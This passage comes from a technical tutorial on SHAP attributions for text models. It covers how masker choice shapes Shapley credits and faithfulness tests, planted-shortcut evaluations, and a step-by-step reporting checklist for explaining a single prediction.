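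Their tree should satisfy a consistency condition called the "positive T-property". If the model assigns a region to a category, it must assign every larger region that contains it to the same category. For example, if it classifies a dog's face as a dog, it must also classify the whole animal as a dog. Text can easily violate this condition. In the earlier example, the model gave "good" a 0.9 probability of being positive and "not good" 0.2, so any tree that joins the two words violates it. Zhou and colleagues' proof that O-Shap satisfies the condition assumes that a merged region's score is about the average of its parts' scores. For "not good", that average would be 0.65, but the model's score is 0.2.

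O-Shap's results were mixed on photographs with marked objects. Its explanations overlapped more closely with the objects' outlines than ordinary SHAP's did (0.34 against 0.28), but ordinary SHAP scored higher on a test that used rectangular boxes around the objects (0.61 against 0.47). Both tests assume that a good explanation highlights the object, even if the model relies on the background. This assumption favours groups that follow visible edges. The comparison between groupings consists mainly of example images, which are clearer evidence that the choice of groups changes the explanation than of which choice is right.

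The existing CoalitionExplainer can make that comparison for text by explaining the same prediction with the same masker under two trees, for example one from punctuation and one from a parser. If every group is fully split, any difference between the credits comes from the trees. For a short phrase, the analyst can also compute the Shapley values exactly and check whether a word like "great" loses credit only because of the group it was put in.

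## Checking an explanation against known model behaviour

Two maskers can give different credits for the same prediction. The usual tests of which explanation is better also remove tokens and record how the score changes, so they require a masker too, and the choice of that masker can decide the result.

### Tests that use the explanation's own masker

Two common tests are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the drop in score when the highest-ranked tokens are absent, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens are present, and should be small.

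Suppose a classifier gives the two-word review "gripping finale" a 0.9 probability of being positive, and that its other scores depend on the masker:

| Words present | Score with deletion | Score with [MASK] |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "gripping" | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| "finale" | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With deletion, the Shapley values are 0.30 for "gripping" and 0.10 for "finale". With [MASK], they are 0.15 and 0.25, so "finale" ranks first. Removing each explanation's top word gives these drops:

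| Explanation | Top word | Drop if the test deletes it | Drop if the test masks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| made with deletion | "gripping" | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| made with [MASK] | "finale" | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Each explanation scores better when the test uses its own masker. Sufficiency gives the same results. Keeping only "gripping" lowers the model's output by 0.1 under deletion and 0.3 under [MASK], while keeping only "finale" lowers it by 0.3 under deletion and 0.2 under [MASK]. Both explanations contain the exact Shapley values for their maskers, so scoring worse on a test doesn't reveal an error in either.

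With two tokens, this outcome is certain whenever the maskers rank them differently. The difference between the tokens' Shapley values is v({i}) − v({j}), so the higher-ranked token is the one that scores higher alone under that masker. The outcome isn't guaranteed for longer texts, because the test removes tokens in one order while Shapley's formula averages over all orders. But Pham and colleagues found the same pattern in real classifiers when they compared deletion with BERT's replacements.

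SHAP's *Text Data Explanation Benchmarking* demonstrates a "keep positive" test on a model that translates English into Spanish. The test restores tokens to a masked text, starting with those with the most positive credit, and measures the area under the curve of scores. The code passes the explainer's own masker to the test, but the masker is a separate argument, so a user could pass a different one and check whether the explanation still does well.

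Infidelity, another common test, uses the credits to predict how much the score will change when someone perturbs the input, and averages the squared errors. Sarpong and Commey give a formula for the explanation with the lowest possible infidelity under a given set of perturbations. Other perturbations generally favour a different explanation, so the choice of perturbations largely determines which explanation scores best.

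Amara and colleagues checked whether their comparison of SyntaxShap with other methods depended on how the test masked words. They masked words either by blocking attention to them or by replacing them with random tokens from the vocabulary. The results hardly differed for Mistral 7B. For GPT-2, explanations looked slightly less faithful with random tokens, which Amara and colleagues attribute to random words changing the context. The ranking of the methods was the same either way.

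That is reassuring about Amara and colleagues' comparison, but it isn't a full test of circularity, because they used attention masks to produce the explanations and changed the masker only in the evaluation. A full test would also produce explanations with random tokens and check whether they score better when the evaluation uses random tokens.

Retraining a model without the top-ranked tokens avoids testing it on unfamiliar text, but the test can fail when features are redundant. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth et al., 2021) describes a model that relies on one feature when a second would serve equally well. Once the first is removed, the retrained model uses the second and loses no accuracy, so the test wrongly rejects an explanation that named the first.

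### Planting a shortcut

These problems are easier to avoid if the tester knows in advance what the model uses. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, trained such models by planting special tokens in two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments. They copied some of the texts, inserted the tokens at random positions, and set the labels according to the tokens. This made each dataset 20% larger. They tested three kinds of shortcut:

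- Single token: #0 or #1 gives the label.
- Token in context: #0 or #1 gives the label, but only if a third special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. BERT models trained on the enlarged datasets labelled at least 99.7% of the altered test texts correctly. Models trained only on the original data got 50% right, so the ordinary words did not help predict the altered labels.

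These checks show that the planted tokens determine the label, but the other words could still affect the score. For example, a model might be slightly more confident when a review's sentiment agrees with the planted token. The test is therefore better for checking whether an explanation ranks the planted tokens first than whether it gives them all the credit.

Bastings and colleagues didn't test SHAP, but they tested LIME, which also scores many partly masked copies of a text, with three removal rules. The table gives the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted ones, for BERT with 3,000 copies of each text, averaged over the three datasets:

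| Removal rule | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| symbol for an unknown word | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| [MASK] | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| deletion | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

All three rules nearly always found the single token. For the harder shortcuts, the unknown-word symbol did best on average, perhaps because it appeared in BERT's fine-tuning data and [MASK] did not. The ranking differed for an LSTM, an older kind of network. On the Wikipedia comments, deletion found more of the token-in-context shortcut than the unknown-word symbol (0.96 against 0.85). Every result comes from a single trained model, so the small differences may be due to chance.

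For BERT, ranking tokens by the size of the model's gradient, which needs no masker, did even better, scoring between 0.87 and 1.00 on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. The ranking doesn't show whether a token raised or lowered the model's output, and it doesn't divide that output among the tokens, but it may be enough for someone who only wants to find a suspicious word.

Zhou and colleagues removed competing clues by assigning the labels at random before planting a feature, so any accuracy above chance had to come from that feature. They trained 100 image classifiers to distinguish similar bird species, and marked one of the two classes with a watermark, blurring or another alteration. For the models with over 95% accuracy, a correct explanation should have given almost all the credit to the altered region. SHAP did best of the five methods, but on average it gave that region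 only 69% of the credit when the region covered 40% of the image. It was also worse at finding faint watermarks, which developers need the most help with, than conspicuous ones.

In one set of text experiments, researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in reviews labelled negative. The classifier reached 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of its total attention weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Attention weights are therefore a poor guide to what this classifier used.

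Neither study computed Shapley values for text, but we can work out what they should be. With a single planted token, the token added to each review is chosen at random, so it is independent of the other words. Interventional and conditional values then agree, and both give zero to any word the model ignores. Success on this test therefore can't show which value function is better.

An ordered pair in fixed positions behaves like "Franc" and "isco". Conditional values split the credit equally between the two. Interventional values also depend on how the model scores pairs that never occur, such as #1 followed by #1.

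Deletion measures how much the planted token #1 changes the prediction the model would make without it. When the token is absent, a model trained on the enlarged dataset can go by the review's ordinary sentiment, so #1 gets a lot of credit in a scathing review, where it reverses the prediction, and little in a glowing one. Scathing reviews are therefore a clearer test. Bastings and colleagues also ran their experiments on texts where the shortcut reversed the original label and got very similar results.

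### A word the model cannot use

The test can distinguish interventional from conditional values only if the text includes a word that the model can't use but that predicts a word it does use. "San" was such a word in the two-word test case. With a real network, a developer can create one by adding a step that replaces a chosen word with a fixed neutral word before the network receives the text.

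Suppose every message consists of a tag, "urgent" or "routine", and a planted word, #1 or #0. The added step overwrites the tag. The network returns 1 if it finds #1 anywhere and 0 otherwise. Both tags and both planted words are equally common, and in 90% of messages "urgent" goes with #1 or "routine" with #0. For the message "urgent #1", the credits are:

| Value function | Credit for "#1" | Credit for "urgent" |
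|---|---|---|
| interventional | 0.5 | 0 |
| conditional | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| deletion, if the step finds the tag by its spelling | 1 | 0 |
| deletion, if the step overwrites whatever comes first | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Using one [MASK] per absent word would also give "urgent" zero, while the credit for "#1" would depend on the network's score for [MASK].

In the last row, deleting "urgent" moves "#1" into the position that the added step overwrites, much as deleting "San" moved "Francisco". A developer who saw the 0.5 could replace "urgent" with "routine" and find that the score stays at 1.

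The conditional credit of 0.2 would fail a test of which words the program uses, but it correctly reflects that someone who sees only "urgent" should raise their estimate of the score from 0.5 to 0.9. If the tag and the planted word match in a share q of messages, the tag's conditional value is (q − 0.5)/2. A fair test of a conditional explanation would vary q and check whether the credit follows this formula. If an infilling model still gave the tag 0.2 when q was 0.5, the explanation would be wrong about both the program and the data.

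The same distinction applies to the probabilistic score of Shilpika and colleagues, which averages over possible replacements for one prompt token. They say the score concerns only the distribution of text and that they make no claims about the "model decision process". Testing whether the score identifies the words a model uses would therefore check a claim they don't make.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" on a model with a known shortcut before explaining the real one. This can expose a bad masker or a coding mistake. Passing the dry run is weaker evidence that the method will work on the real model, because that model may respond differently to masked text and may rely on combinations of features that nobody planted.

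### Credit and the effect of changing the actual text

Even a correct Shapley value may not answer a reader's question. People often want to know what would happen if a phrase were missing from the actual text, whereas a Shapley value also averages over texts that lack many other words. Mohammadi, in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, uses invented cases to show how far apart the two can be. In each case below, two words or edits have equal Shapley values:

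| Case | Neither present | Either one present | Both present | Shapley value of each | Effect of removing one when both are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| each needs the other | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | score falls by 2 |
| each can replace the other | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | no change |
| the effects cancel | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | score rises by 2 |

"Costs" and "$200" could be an example of the first case, if a price affects the score only when both are present. In the second case, a removal test would wrongly mark whichever word it removed first as useless. Zhou and colleagues make the same objection. In the third case, two large effects in opposite directions cancel, giving a Shapley value of zero.

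The effect of rewording can differ from Shapley credit even more, because the calculation for the original text doesn't include the model's score for the new wording. In another of Mohammadi's cases, the price gets all the credit and the surrounding text gets none, but an equivalent wording changes the score by an arbitrary amount M. In the reverse case, an equivalent wording doesn't change the score, but the surrounding text gets nearly all the credit because replacing it with placeholders lowers the score so much. For example, if the placeholders lower the score by 9 when the price is absent and by 10 when it is present, the text gets 9.5 and the price gets 0.5.

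Mohammadi also measured such gaps in Muse Glimmer, a language model from Meta. The model had to choose between flight A, which cost $200 and took five hours, and flight B, which cost $350 and took two. The score was the log-odds of answering A, and an underscore replaced each removed word. Removing "$350" from the complete question lowered the score by 1.50, even though its Shapley value of −0.03 suggests it hardly mattered. The Shapley value is smaller because it also averages in the price's effect on versions of the question with few other words, where a price means little.

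The effect of rewording also depended on the rest of the question. Writing "only $200" raised the probability of choosing flight A from 0.438 to 0.531. Mohammadi made the same change in 1,024 versions of the question, produced by combining ten small edits to its wording and layout. It raised the probability in 347 versions, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248. The change had a Shapley value of 0.03, close to zero because the increases and decreases largely cancelled out.

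Running the model on both the original and the edited text shows what removing or rewording a phrase does, without any Shapley values. Mohammadi recommends reporting each word's Shapley value alongside the effects of adding the word alone and of removing it from the full text.

### A procedure for one prediction

An analyst explaining a single prediction can combine these checks as follows:

1. Write down the question before computing anything, and choose the main value function to match. Chen and colleagues' loan applicant, who wants to know what to change, needs a different one from a researcher looking for causal genes. Deciding in advance also makes it harder to pick whichever masker gives the most convenient answer.
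2. Fix the output score and the tokens or groups that receive credit, and keep them the same for every masker.
3. Try the settings on a model with a planted shortcut or a word it cannot use.
4. Explain the prediction with the main masker and at least two others, such as a different placeholder and words from other texts. Repeat each run with a new random seed or a larger budget to measure the noise.
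5. Compare the signs of the largest credits, then the ranks. The sizes are harder to compare, because the score with everything absent may differ between maskers.
6. Remove and reword the most important phrases in the actual text.

If a word's SHAP value is +0.30 when [MASK] replaces it and −0.10 when words from other texts replace it, and repeated runs differ by about 0.02, noise can't explain the change of sign. The analyst should report both values and what each compares the word with, because their average wouldn't measure the word's effect relative to either replacement. If all the maskers give the word a positive value, the conclusion that it raises the model's output is more secure but not certain, because several placeholders can disturb a model in the same way.

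Sarpong and Commey recommend a similar order for investigating disagreements. The analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same score and use the same features, then compares their value functions and baselines, and then measures the approximation error against a run with a larger budget. The analyst should report that the methods truly disagree only if all of these match.

How words are grouped into players deserves as much attention as the masker. Mohammadi explained sixteen flight questions with Qwen 3.8 27B, another language model, and added up the absolute values of the credits. With every word separate, prices and travel times received a median of 19.1% of the total. Other placeholders and output scales gave between 16.4% and 24.6%. Joining each price or time to its neighbouring words raised the figure to 40.8%, and pooling all the remaining words into one player raised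 it to 64.7%. These figures are medians for a category of words, so the credits for individual words may have changed more between placeholders.

Sarpong and Commey's checklist for reporting an explanation has ten items. The table applies it to the DistilBERT explanation of "What a great movie! if you have no taste.":

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and score | DistilBERT sentiment classifier; log-odds of a positive review |
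| 2. Features and display | tokens with signed credits, marking those that share a group's total |
| 3. Baseline | one [MASK] per token, with a score of −0.691 |
| 4. Value function | one fixed baseline, with no averaging over other texts |
| 5. Choice of coalitions | partition explainer, with a tree based on adjacency and punctuation |
| 6. Axioms | completeness holds; the dummy axiom can fail inside unsplit groups |
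| 7. Budget and randomness | 48 model runs, no random sampling |
| 8. Sanity check | whether the credits change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | at least one test of each |
| 10. Known weaknesses | unfamiliar masked text; equal sharing within unsplit groups |

For text, the analyst should also state under item 3 whether the masker collapses neighbouring placeholders into one. Under item 9, the analyst should name the masker used in the faithfulness test. If it is the same masker as in item 3, the analyst should repeat the test with a different masker and report both results.
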